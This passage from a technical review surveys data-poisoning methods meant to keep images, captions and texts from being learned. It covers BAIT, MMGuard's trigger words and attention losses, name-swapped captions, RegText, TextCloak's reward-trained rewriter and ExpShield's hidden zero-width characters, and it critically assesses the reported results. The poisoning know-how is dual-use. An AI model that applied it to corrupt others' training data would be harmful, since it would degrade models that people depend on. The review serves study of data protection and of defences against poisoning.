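Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones a few at a time, and accuracy fell steadily. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. The poison kept the parameters nearly still in networks trained from scratch, but in the pretrained network they moved about as far as with clean data, and accuracy on clean test images rose together with training accuracy.

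Computing the perturbations on a pretrained surrogate barely helped, as the pretrained network still reached 59.84% accuracy with ordinary error-minimizing noise. The surrogate can already classify the pictures from their content, so its loss can be low even if the noise has little effect.

### Noise that overrides the picture

Their remedy, BAIT, requires the noise to win against the content. Each class $i$ has its own perturbation $\delta^i$. During the search, the program puts the perturbation of another class on the picture and asks for the label of that other class:

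$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),\quad i\neq j$$

For example, the surrogate should classify a picture of a dog with the cat perturbation as "cat". It trains on dogs with the dog perturbation and the label "dog", which is also the data the protector releases. Class-targeted error maximization releases dogs carrying features of another class, whereas BAIT uses mismatched pictures only while searching for the perturbations.

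The program makes this harder in three stages, targeting first the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then a random wrong class, and finally the least likely one. The first stage alone lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 23.68%, and all three lowered it to 14.40%.

BAIT resists JPEG compression well. At quality 50, accuracy was only 17.12%. It rose to 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% for clean images, but compression that strong visibly damages the images. With ordinary error-minimizing noise, which was much more fragile, accuracy rose to 68.22% even at quality 90.

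Like the older poisons, BAIT fails when it covers only part of the data. With 90% of the pictures altered, the network reached 71.88% accuracy, slightly more than the 67.57% it got from the clean 10% alone. Pretraining makes this problem worse for the protector, since a pretrained network needs few clean examples.

### Frozen early layers

Many people save computation by freezing some layers of a pretrained network. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that the choice of which layers to freeze matters a great deal. They used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

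| Training data | Early two blocks frozen | Late two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| Error-minimizing | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| Autoregressive patterns | 79.27 | 12.41 |

Frozen early blocks filter out most of the noise. Their features for a poisoned picture and its clean original had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Wang and colleagues connect this filtering to the early layers having learned to detect broad shapes and gradual changes, where natural pictures have most of their energy. The perturbations have relatively more of their energy in fine detail. A network trained from scratch, unlike one with frozen early blocks, can adapt its early layers to the noise.

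Noise computed on the exact pretrained weights the trainer started from restored much of the protection, lowering accuracy to 28% in one difficult setting. Accuracy rose to 45% or more when the trainer started from different weights.

Their own method adds a penalty during surrogate training that keeps the early-layer features of a poisoned picture statistically similar to those of the clean picture in a pretrained network, so the noise has to act through features that such layers preserve. When the early layers of an ImageNet model were frozen, the method held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for ordinary error-minimizing noise. This is a large improvement, but accuracy was still well above chance, and it rose to 47.17% when the pretraining put extra emphasis on class information in the early layers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the other group's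 method, so it is unclear which works better.

### Chat models that take pictures

A vision-language chat model answers questions about pictures. An image network divides the picture into patches and converts them into tokens, which a language model reads together with the question. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, and fine-tuning lowers

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j}\log p_\theta\big(y_j\mid y_{<j},\,x,\,q\big)$$

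where $x$ is the picture, $q$ the question, $y_j$ the next token of the correct answer and $y_{<j}$ the tokens before it. Both halves of the model have had extensive pretraining, and the question often gives away part of the answer. Noise in the picture alone therefore leaves a lot to learn from.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, designed a poison called MMGuard for models trained on images with text. It adds noise of up to 8/255 to the image and inserts a short trigger of ordinary words into the question, leaving the answer unchanged. They tested triggers of one to nine tokens and found that longer ones gave stronger protection but made the text less natural.

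The search alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate for a few steps and updating the noise and trigger. To choose words, it ranks candidates by gradient and then computes the actual loss for the best ones, because inserting a word can change how the model tokenizes the neighbouring text. Skipping the fine-tuning weakened the protection considerably, whereas an untrained surrogate had worked best for the small text classifiers of 2023.

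MMGuard's main addition concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token in the language model takes information from earlier ones. For a set of tokens $S$, let $\bar A_k(S)$ be the distribution of their attention in layer $k$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. MMGuard steers this attention towards a target set $R$ by lowering

$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{KL}\big(U_R\,\|\,\bar A_k(S)\big)$$

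where $U_R$ spreads attention evenly over $R$, and $K$ is the number of layers used. One version directs the answer's attention to the trigger and the most heavily perturbed patches, and the trigger's attention to those patches. A second version only requires the answer's attention to differ from its normal pattern, in the hope that this carries over better to other models. Each version adds its attention loss to the training loss. An error-maximizing variant keeps the attention loss but reverses the sign of the training loss.

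Zhao and colleagues prove that if $\ell_{\text{mass}}\le\eta$ for the answer's attention to the trigger, then the attention on clean and protected inputs must differ by at least $1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$, where a difference of 1 means no overlap. With $\eta=0.02$, the difference is at least 0.9. The result is true almost by definition, since a model cannot attend to a trigger that isn't there. It doesn't show that the model's answers get worse. The theorem also covers the perturbed patches, but only because the proof treats them as missing from the clean image. The clean image has patches in the same places, and the model could still attend to them.

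### Models the protector did not use

The experiments covered nine open models with 2 to 11 billion parameters and six question sets on subjects including street scenes, school science, medical scans and scanned documents. When the trainer fine-tuned the same model that the protector had used as the surrogate (Qwen3-VL-4B), accuracy often fell to the zero-shot level or lower. Other models in the Qwen family lost less accuracy.

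The most realistic test used five models from other families, with the perturbations computed on two surrogate models. The table shows percentage test accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. The MMGuard columns show results for the version that directs attention to specific tokens.

| Model | Zero-shot | Clean fine-tuning | Noise and trigger without attention loss | MMGuard | MMGuard, error-maximizing |
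|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 0.0 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.5 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 53.9 | 59.2 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 7.3 | 52.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 0.0 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 51.3 |

MMGuard lowered accuracy by about four to seven points on this question set, and the drops on the others were similar. It removed 72% of InternVL's fine-tuning gain over zero-shot accuracy, 40% of LLaVA's, and only 10% to 12% of the gains of the other three models.

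The zero-shot score is a poor baseline for those three models. Many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain a score of 0.0%. The test counts only exact matches with the listed answers, and these models probably replied in full sentences. If so, most of their gain came from learning to answer briefly, which the poison did not prevent. InternVL and LLaVA already answered in the right form, so their results are better evidence of whether the models learned from the content.

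The test sets are also small. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, InternVL fell from 60.8% to its zero-shot level of 54.9%, so the apparently complete protection rests on a difference of nine questions out of 153. The evidence for a real effect is that MMGuard lowered accuracy for all five models on all six question sets. Noise without the attention loss was less reliable. On RealWorldQA, noise in the picture alone raised Llama's score from 56.6% to 61.4%.

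Error minimization and error maximization worked about equally well as poisons. Error-minimizing versions made the training loss 10 to 100 times lower than on clean data, as expected of a shortcut. With error-maximizing versions, the loss levelled off well above the clean loss, so the models had trouble fitting the examples. On images, by contrast, networks fitted the error-maximizing poison almost perfectly.

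Three members of the research team and three language models rated 60 protected examples on a scale from 1 to 3. The protected images scored 2.52 for naturalness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The score for the text fell from 2.86 to 2.00, where 2 means understandable but awkward. The rating for whether a person could answer the question from the image and text fell from 2.73 to 2.33 after protection, so the protection also makes the data less useful to honest users.

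### Compression, paraphrase and clean data

Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of removing the protection. After ordinary image or text processing, models fine-tuned on protected data were still up to about 11 points less accurate than models fine-tuned on clean data processed the same way. Altering the images weakened the poison more than standardizing punctuation, capitalization and spacing, which leaves the trigger words in place. An operation abbreviated RCP, probably random cropping and padding, was the most effective, ahead of JPEG compression and blurring.

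Purification worked better. A diffusion model and other tools for cleaning pictures reduced the gap to about four points. Paraphrasing or normalizing the text with a language model left a gap of three to eight points, because some of the trigger often survived. Treating both picture and text reduced the gap to less than four points on all three question sets tested. Zhao and colleagues stress how much computation it takes to run such models over every example. But a trainer may find that acceptable, since making the protection also takes a lot of computation, about three seconds per example on four high-end graphics processors.

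Adversarial training closed the gap on RealWorldQA but lowered accuracy on clean data by about 28 points, so training on the protected data without it gave a better model.

Zhao and colleagues also mixed protected and clean examples in different proportions. Accuracy was lower than with fully clean training at nearly every ratio, and they conclude that even partial coverage introduces a harmful pattern. This conclusion doesn't follow without a comparison with training on the clean examples alone, like the one in the tests on CIFAR-10 and film reviews.

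### Natural captions with another person's name

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel*, rewrite image captions in fluent English to stop a chat model from learning to identify a person. They leave the images unchanged. In the milder version, a language model writes captions that mention a second person alongside the first. In the stronger version, the captions mention only the second person, so a photograph of Donald Trump has a caption about Joe Biden. The captions must read naturally, but there is no numerical limit on the changes.

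They added between 5 and 100 such pairs to a general collection of captioned pictures and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on the mixture. The table shows the percentage of 200 clean photographs in which the model then identified Trump.

| Training pairs showing Trump | 100 pairs | 20 pairs | 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 |
| Error-minimizing image noise | 95.0 | 90.0 | 81.0 |
| Class-targeted error-maximizing image noise | 98.5 | 85.5 | 64.0 |
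| MEM | 98.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| Caption with both names | 93.5 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Caption with the other name only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Other name only, plus image noise | 81.5 | 54.5 | 41.5 |

None of the earlier poisons had a useful effect with 100 photographs. Error-maximizing noise and MEM had some effect with 10 or 20, when the model had less to learn from. In a second experiment with film stars, image noise alone made identification almost perfect for all three people tested.

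Replacing the name reduced identification to zero for Trump and for 10 of 11 pairs of film stars. A caption that names Biden under a picture of Trump is false, so the method is close to ordinary mislabelling, although Yi and colleagues say it introduces no factual misinformation. The 2021 poisons avoided mislabelling by keeping every label correct. The milder version is closer to that approach, but it hardly worked for Trump. Its results for the film stars ranged from 16.7% to 100%, depending on the second name.

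Adding noise to the pictures undid much of the effect of the false name. A plausible reason is that the model used the noise as a shortcut, linking the false name to it rather than to Trump's face, and then relied on what it had already learned about his appearance when shown clean photographs.

That explanation assumes the model could already recognize Trump's face, but Yi and colleagues do not report its zero-shot score. Without that baseline, a score of zero could mean either that the model learned nothing about him or that the false captions replaced what it had learned earlier. The difference would matter a great deal for a private person, whom the model has never seen.

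The experiments did not include cropping, compression or paraphrasing either. Changes to the picture should make no difference, since it carries no perturbation, and a paraphrase would normally keep the false name. Correctly captioned photographs of the same person are a more serious threat to the poison, because the experiments included none alongside the falsely captioned ones. A trainer could also run an existing face recognizer over the data and discard pairs whose face and name don't match, but this would work only for people the recognizer can already identify.

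## Fine-tuned language models, 2024–2026

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, correctly labels 91.6% of a standard set of film reviews as positive or negative without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean reviews adds only six percentage points, so a poison can prevent little further learning. The model may also have learned enough about reviews to classify them without relying on a shortcut that a poison provides.

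Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping the model's original parameters fixed and training small matrices added to them.

### Falling below zero-shot

Some of the poisons below lower a model's score below its zero-shot level, the score it had before fine-tuning. This adds little for an owner who only wants the data to be useless for training, because a trainer with a few clean test questions will notice the drop and go back to the original model. It matters more if the owner wants to deter trainers from using the data.

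A low score also doesn't prove that the model failed to learn from the content. It may have learned something useful and still answer badly because it relies on a cue that is missing from clean text. Or it may give the right answer in a form that the test doesn't accept.

### How RegText ranks words

Java and colleagues wanted a poison that needs no surrogate model. Their method, RegText, came out in 2024 and inserts words that are strongly associated with one class. For each class $y$, it scores every word $w$ in the training set, apart from very common words such as "the":

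$$\text{score}(w,y)=\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)}-2\log_2(1+F_w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of all words that are $w$, $p(y)$ is the share of words that come from texts of class $y$, and $p(w,y)$ is the share that meet both conditions. $F_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs. The first term is a variant of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The second term penalizes frequent words. It is meant to exclude words like "good", which express an opinion, and leave words like "Nolan", a director's name that happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews.

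The table ranks three words for the positive class, using invented counts from a million words of reviews, half of them positive.

| Word | Occurrences | Share in positive reviews | First term | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nolan | 50 | 96% | −27.8 | 11.3 | −39.1 |
| great | 2,000 | 80% | −17.9 | 21.9 | −39.8 |
| movie | 10,000 | 50% | −15.3 | 26.6 | −41.9 |

"Nolan" wins, as intended, but not because it is rare. With an exponent of 3 and a penalty weight of 2, the effects of frequency almost cancel. If $s_w$ is the share of a word's occurrences that fall in class $y$, the score simplifies to

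$$3\log_2 s_w+2\log_2\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}+\text{constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every word in the class. The first part is highest for words that occur in one class only. The second part slightly lowers the score of rare words, by 2 for a word that occurs once and by almost nothing for one that occurs a hundred times. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, would score −40.9 in the example, below "great". The formula therefore selects words that are nearly exclusive to a class and reasonably common within it.

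The chosen words fit this reading. Negative reviews received "boll", probably from Uwe Boll, a director whose films reviewers tend to dislike. One world-news article received "karzai", the name of Afghanistan's president at the time.

Java and colleagues instead argue that the method works because rare words carry more information and so produce larger gradients. In a recurrent network trained on reviews, they found that gradients shrank as words became more frequent. But a word stops being rare once the protector has put it into nearly every text of a class. The training set here has 96,000 articles in four classes from AG-News, the news collection used in 2023, so each inserted word would occur about 24,000 times. The method probably works for the same reason as the label hints of 2023, symbols that marked each class.

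### One per cent of the words

RegText inserts its words at random positions and leaves the labels unchanged. It uses one word per class for AG-News and for IMDb, a set of film reviews. It uses ten for Polarity, a mix of tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting insults.

The stated budget is 1% of the words in each text, rounded down. That would allow no insertions in texts of fewer than 100 words, but the published examples have two insertions in texts of roughly 20 to 60 words, or 3% to 10%. The reported word overlap between original and altered texts also implies more than 1%. For short texts, the program evidently used a budget several times larger than the stated one.

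Java and colleagues call the insertions imperceptible because an automatic grammar checker found new errors in only 3% to 4% of texts, but readers would notice far more. One altered article describes "a stinging attack piston on Silverstone". Anyone training a model on the data would also find "piston" immediately if they counted the words in each class.

### What RegText did to six models

The table shows percent accuracy on clean test data for some of the six models. "Instruct" marks versions trained further to follow instructions.

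| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Clean fine-tuning | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| IMDb | Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.7 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| IMDb | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 |
| AG-News | GPT-4o-mini | 77.9 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
| AG-News | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 91.0 | 38.0 |
| Polarity | GPT-4o-mini | 63.7 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Polarity | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.6 | 65.8 | 51.0 |
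| Polarity | Mistral 7B | 15.4 | 66.1 | 57.9 |

On IMDb, fine-tuning on clean reviews raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 6.2 points, while fine-tuning on reviews altered by RegText lowered it by 4.1. Five of the six models ended below their zero-shot accuracy after training on the altered reviews. All six fitted those reviews almost perfectly, as expected if they had learned the inserted words as a shortcut.

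The poisoned GPT-4o-mini still classified seven out of eight clean reviews correctly. RegText made the reviews useless for training this model, but it does not stop a company from using the model to work out what people think.

The results on Polarity are weaker. The models were trained on ten tasks and tested on 18 others, and only one of the six scored below its zero-shot level. RegText removed half of GPT-4o-mini's gain from fine-tuning but only 16% of Mistral's. Many of these tasks have just two possible answers, so Mistral's zero-shot score of 15.4% can't reflect its understanding. The test counts only exact matches with the expected answer, and Mistral probably phrased its answers differently. If so, most of its gain came from learning the answer format, which the inserted words did not hide.

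Java and colleagues tested whether the choice of words matters by putting random words in the same positions in the Polarity texts. Clean fine-tuning raised Llama's score by 31.3 points. Random words cut that gain to 20.3 points, and RegText cut it to 12.5. For the Instruct version, the changes were +7.3, +2.9 and −7.5 points, in the same order. RegText did more harm, but random words removed more than a third of the gain in Llama and more than half in the Instruct version. One fixed random word per class would be a more informative control, because the ranking formula may add nothing beyond tying each word to a class.

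### An unequal comparison with error minimization

Java and colleagues compared RegText mainly with the error-minimizing word search of 2023. That search is slow, so they ran it on only part of each dataset and left the rest clean, whereas RegText covered nearly all of the data. The search altered 500 of 22,500 IMDb reviews (2%), 3,200 of 96,000 AG-News articles (3%) and 4,000 of 8,778 Polarity texts (46%).

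On IMDb, all six models scored about the same with the error-minimizing data as with clean data. Because 98% of the reviews were unaltered, this result would be expected from any method, so the comparison does not show that RegText is the better poison.

The AG-News scores are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini's score fell to 72.2% when 3% of the articles carried error-minimizing changes, lower than with RegText. Llama Instruct's score rose from 80.0% after clean training to 91.0% with the same altered articles mixed in. Altering so few articles seems unlikely to have either effect, so differences of ten points on this dataset may be due to chance.

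### Simple ways around RegText

Java and colleagues augmented the altered Polarity texts with synonyms, spelling mistakes and extra words. This raised Llama's gain over zero-shot from 12.5 to 18.5 points, compared with 29.4 for clean texts augmented the same way. They did not try deleting words that occur almost only in one class, which is the obvious treatment.

They also put clean solved examples in the prompt at test time. The poisoned model then scored lower than the original model given the same examples, by 16.5 points with four examples and 24.2 with eight. They did not run this test on a model fine-tuned on clean data, so fine-tuning itself might be partly responsible for the gap. With eight examples and no fine-tuning, the original model's score rose from 33.6% to 60.4%, close to what clean fine-tuning achieved, so someone with a few clean examples may not need the protected data.

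### Rewarding the harm itself

Class-based marks are of little use when someone trains a model to solve mathematics problems or write programs, because the answers have no fixed classes. In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced TextCloak for these tasks. It rewrites each question in fluent English and leaves the answer unchanged. Largely the same team made MMGuard for models trained on images with text.

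The team argues that a low training loss is a poor goal for a language model, because the model can fit the altered questions easily and still keep what it learned in pretraining. TextCloak therefore aims directly at poor performance on clean questions after training:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\psi^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\psi;\,\tilde x,\,y)$$

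The model with parameters $\phi$ rewrites the original questions as $\tilde x$. The surrogate, with parameters $\psi$, trains on $\tilde x$ and the correct answers $y$. Metattack, the 2019 attack on graphs, likewise raised a model's loss after training.

Words have no useful gradient here, so the program uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards:

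1. The rewriter, Llama-3-8B, writes four versions of a batch of questions.
2. For each version, the program trains a fresh copy of the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, for one step.
3. It measures that copy's loss on a few clean questions, usually eight.
4. It compares the four rewards and adjusts the rewriter towards the better versions.

The reward for each version is

$$r=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\min(0,\,S_{\text{sem}}-0.9)+\min(0,\,S_{\text{nat}}-0.9)$$

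$S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how similar the original and rewritten texts are in meaning, computed with a separate language model. $S_{\text{nat}}$ compares their perplexities. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and is usually high for unnatural writing. A rewritten text is penalized only if either score is below 0.9.

Suppose the four versions give clean losses of 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and the first has a similarity of only 0.7. Its penalty of 0.2 reduces its reward to 1.1, the same as the second version's. The program subtracts the average reward, 1.05, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.05, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. It then makes the first two versions more likely and the other two less likely.

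One training step changes the surrogate very little, so real differences in loss are probably tiny. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them, along with any noise from measuring the loss on eight questions.

Training the rewriter takes between 1.4 and 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset. After that, protecting a question takes 0.1 to 1.6 seconds.

### Six tasks with one model

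Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which was also the surrogate model. The datasets cover school science (ARC-Challenge), many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), reading comprehension (RACE), programming (HumanEval) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table gives the percentage of clean test questions that the model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Clean | Random tokens appended | RegText | TextCloak |
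|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 37.7 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 38.5 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| RACE | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 74.0 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
| MedQA | 63.6 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 51.7 |

TextCloak lowered the average by 17.7 points. None of the older methods, including the 2023 word search and the caption trigger MEM, lowered it by as much as 3 points. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it slightly more than any of the older methods did.

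ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for three quarters of the total fall, and on both the model ended far below its zero-shot performance. On MATH, RACE and MMLU-Pro, however, it still learned from the protected questions. TextCloak removed only 22% of the gain on MATH and 43% on RACE. The HumanEval result is too imprecise to classify because the test has 32 problems and the score differs from zero-shot by one answer over three runs.

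The training sets were also small, with 100 programming problems and 1,119 to 1,200 questions for each of the other tasks. The full RACE dataset has nearly 98,000 questions. A model trained on all of them might learn more from the content, or it might learn the misleading cues more thoroughly.

### Where the damage comes from

For example, TextCloak inserted "After locating the other endpoint" into a geometry problem from MATH, which gives away a step of the solution. Zhao and colleagues describe such cues as shortcuts. A model that learns to rely on hints during training could plausibly do worse on questions without them, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this by giving the trained model protected test questions. Its accuracy on those should be high if the cues are shortcuts.

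One experiment removed parts of the reward one at a time. In it, the full method scored 42.7% on ARC-Challenge instead of 37.7%, a difference within the variation between runs.

| Reward used to train the rewriter | ARC-Challenge | MATH | MedQA | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 0.96 |
| Meaning and naturalness only | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 0.96 |
| Harm only | 89.6 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 0.12 |
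| None (untrained rewriter) | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 0.91 |

The team concludes that the reward for harm is key to the method. The ARC-Challenge scores partly support this, since accuracy is much higher without that reward. But a rewriter trained only to preserve meaning and write naturally still lowered MedQA accuracy from 67.3% to 47.0%, which is most of the drop caused by the full method. A rewriter trained only to do harm had little effect on any of the three tasks, although its text no longer resembled the original questions.

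The surrogate's loss after one step is therefore a poor predictor of the result of a full training run, at least when nothing else limits the rewriter. The fluent rewrites themselves also seem to hurt the model, for reasons nobody has identified.

### Other models and the answer format

The protector rarely knows which model the trainer will use. Zhao and colleagues tested TextCloak on eight further models, four on each dataset, making 24 combinations. TextCloak gave the lowest accuracy of all the methods in 19 of them. The table shows some of these results.

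| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | Clean | Random tokens appended | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 40.1 |
| RACE, Qwen3-4B | 81.5 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 72.0 |
| RACE, Mistral 7B | 76.8 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 74.2 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 55.6 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-4 | 18.6 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 19.0 |
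| RACE, Phi-4 | 11.2 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 48.0 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the poison can damage related models. However, random tokens did at least as much harm as TextCloak in three of the 24 combinations. In one of these, they cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%. Random tokens contain no designed shortcut, so a large fall below zero-shot accuracy is not by itself evidence of such a shortcut.

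Microsoft's Phi-4 had zero-shot scores of 18.6% on ARC-Challenge and 11.2% on RACE, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It almost certainly gave many answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize. Fine-tuning on clean RACE questions raised its RACE score to 66.9%, and fine-tuning on questions altered by the 2023 word search raised it to 83.1%. The likeliest explanation for this 16-point advantage, which a poison should not produce, is that Phi-4 already understood the passages and its score depended mainly on how well it had learned the answer format.

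Unreadable answers could also explain part of Qwen3-8B's fall to 37.7% on ARC-Challenge. Testing this would require counting them separately from wrong answers. Without that count, the size of the fall is weak evidence about how much scientific knowledge the model lost or can no longer use.

### Whether one fifth of the data is enough

In the image experiments, poisons, including the one Li and colleagues designed for pretrained networks, stopped working once a modest share of the training data was clean.

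TextCloak gave the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions, of which only 20% were protected. The other 80% were clean questions, drawn from a similar dataset in one test and from the same dataset in the other.

| Training questions | ARC-Challenge | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| All clean, first test | 91.2 | 62.7 |
| 20% protected, rest from a similar dataset | 40.8 | 32.0 |
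| All clean, second test | 91.7 | 63.9 |
| 20% protected, rest from the same dataset | 49.2 | 31.3 |

If this result holds up, a few protected questions can spoil a training set, and owners would not need to coordinate. But a shortcut does not explain the result. In the second test, the model trained on about 800 ordinary questions with correct answers, of the same kind as the test questions. Those 800 questions contain no shortcut, so the model should have learned from them, as classifiers do with images and film reviews. They also show the right answer format, so the model is less likely to have simply misunderstood it.

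On MedQA, scores were lower with 20% of the questions protected than with all of them protected, which gave 41.2% in the main experiment. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy partly recovered at intermediate shares and reached the fully protected level only at 80%. These results don't fit a poison whose effect is proportional to its dose. Possible causes include unstable fine-tuning on a small dataset, but only one team has run the experiment. It needs repeating with larger training sets and other models before anyone relies on partial coverage.

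Java and colleagues tested RegText only at 80% to 100% coverage, so their results offer little evidence about lower coverage. In that range, the model's scores on Polarity stayed below its zero-shot score and were lowest at full coverage. The model was probably Llama Instruct, the only one that fell below zero-shot on Polarity in the main experiment.

### Paraphrase, adversarial training and full fine-tuning

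Zhao and colleagues tested whether a trainer who suspects TextCloak could defeat it by having another language model paraphrase every question, by adversarial training, or by simple clean-up such as converting text to lower case or removing punctuation. They report that the protection survived all of these. Adversarial training weakened it the most, as with images, and removing punctuation the least.

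Paraphrasing may well leave much of the effect in place, because a faithful paraphrase of a question that contains a hint will usually keep the hint. But paraphrasing can also lower accuracy by itself. The untrained rewriter, which only paraphrases, lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by ten points. The accuracy loss that remains after a trainer paraphrases the data should therefore be compared with the loss from clean questions paraphrased by the same model.

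The poison's effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. It was strongest when the trainer used soft prompts, which leave the model unchanged and train only a short list of vectors placed before the question. It was weaker under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning has more capacity to adapt to the protected text. This explanation is weak, because better adaptation to misleading questions could equally make the damage worse. A trainer with enough computing power can reduce the damage by choosing full fine-tuning.

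Readers are unlikely to notice TextCloak's protection. Three people and three language models rated 20 questions from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 3, both for showing no sign of manipulation and for usefulness. TextCloak's questions scored 2.82 and 2.91, compared with 2.92 and 2.99 for the originals. The 2023 word search scored 2.25 and 1.65, and MEM's five-token triggers scored 1.35 and 1.94. TextCloak's changes can put part of the solution into the question, which a teacher might object to in an exam.

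### Protecting a text from being memorized

A writer may care less about a model's test score than about whether it can reproduce a private email or an article. *ExpShield* (Liu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, first released in 2024, for preventing such reproduction without trying to make the model worse at anything else.

ExpShield can hide zero-width characters in a web page, or ordinary words that the page's formatting makes invisible. A reader sees the original text, but a program that extracts text for training also collects the hidden parts. One invisible character can change the tokens that a language model reads. GPT-2 reads "language" as one token, but as four with a zero-width space in the middle.

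Liu and colleagues place the insertions at the words that are hardest for a small public model to predict, on the theory that a model memorizes a text mainly through its surprising words. To test the theory, they deleted the 40% of tokens that were hardest to predict, then trained on the rest. An attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data then had an AUC of only about 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a random 40% instead, the AUC was up to 0.68.

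The table gives the highest AUC among several such attacks. In the protected condition, the insertions could be as long as the original text.

| Model and training text | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, medical conversations | 0.888 | 0.590 |
| OPT-350M, company emails | 0.997 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical conversations | 0.986 | 0.630 |

When insertions were limited to 40% of the text's length, the figure for Llama 2 was 0.753. The attacks therefore still work to some degree at moderate budgets, but much less reliably.

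One version of ExpShield chooses the hidden words by optimization, to lower or raise a public model's loss on the inserted words, the original words that follow them, or both. At a very small budget, random insertions barely changed the AUC for GPT-2 (0.881, against 0.888 with no protection). Lowering the loss on the following words reduced it to 0.782, and raising the loss on both sets of words reduced it to 0.788. Error minimization and error maximization were about equally effective, as they were for MMGuard. Lowering the loss only on the inserted words worked less well (0.837), perhaps because the insertions then read like ordinary text, so training did little to make the model depend on them.

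Liu and colleagues also ran the control missing from TextCloak's coverage experiment, comparing training on a mixture of protected and clean text with training on the clean part alone. The table shows how much each raised GPT-2's perplexity on new medical conversations above the 38.3 measured after training on fully clean data.

| Share of texts protected | Protected texts removed | Protected texts kept |
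|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.17 | +0.26 |
| 10% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 50% | +3.78 | +4.31 |
| 80% | +8.62 | +10.91 |

Keeping the protected texts was slightly worse than discarding them at every level. This agrees with the results for images and film reviews and makes TextCloak's collapse at 20% look more unusual, although the two methods have different aims and the models did different tasks.

When ExpShield protected 80% of the texts, the unprotected ones became easier to identify than if nobody had used it, because they stood out. When it protected only 5%, the unprotected texts were slightly harder to identify.

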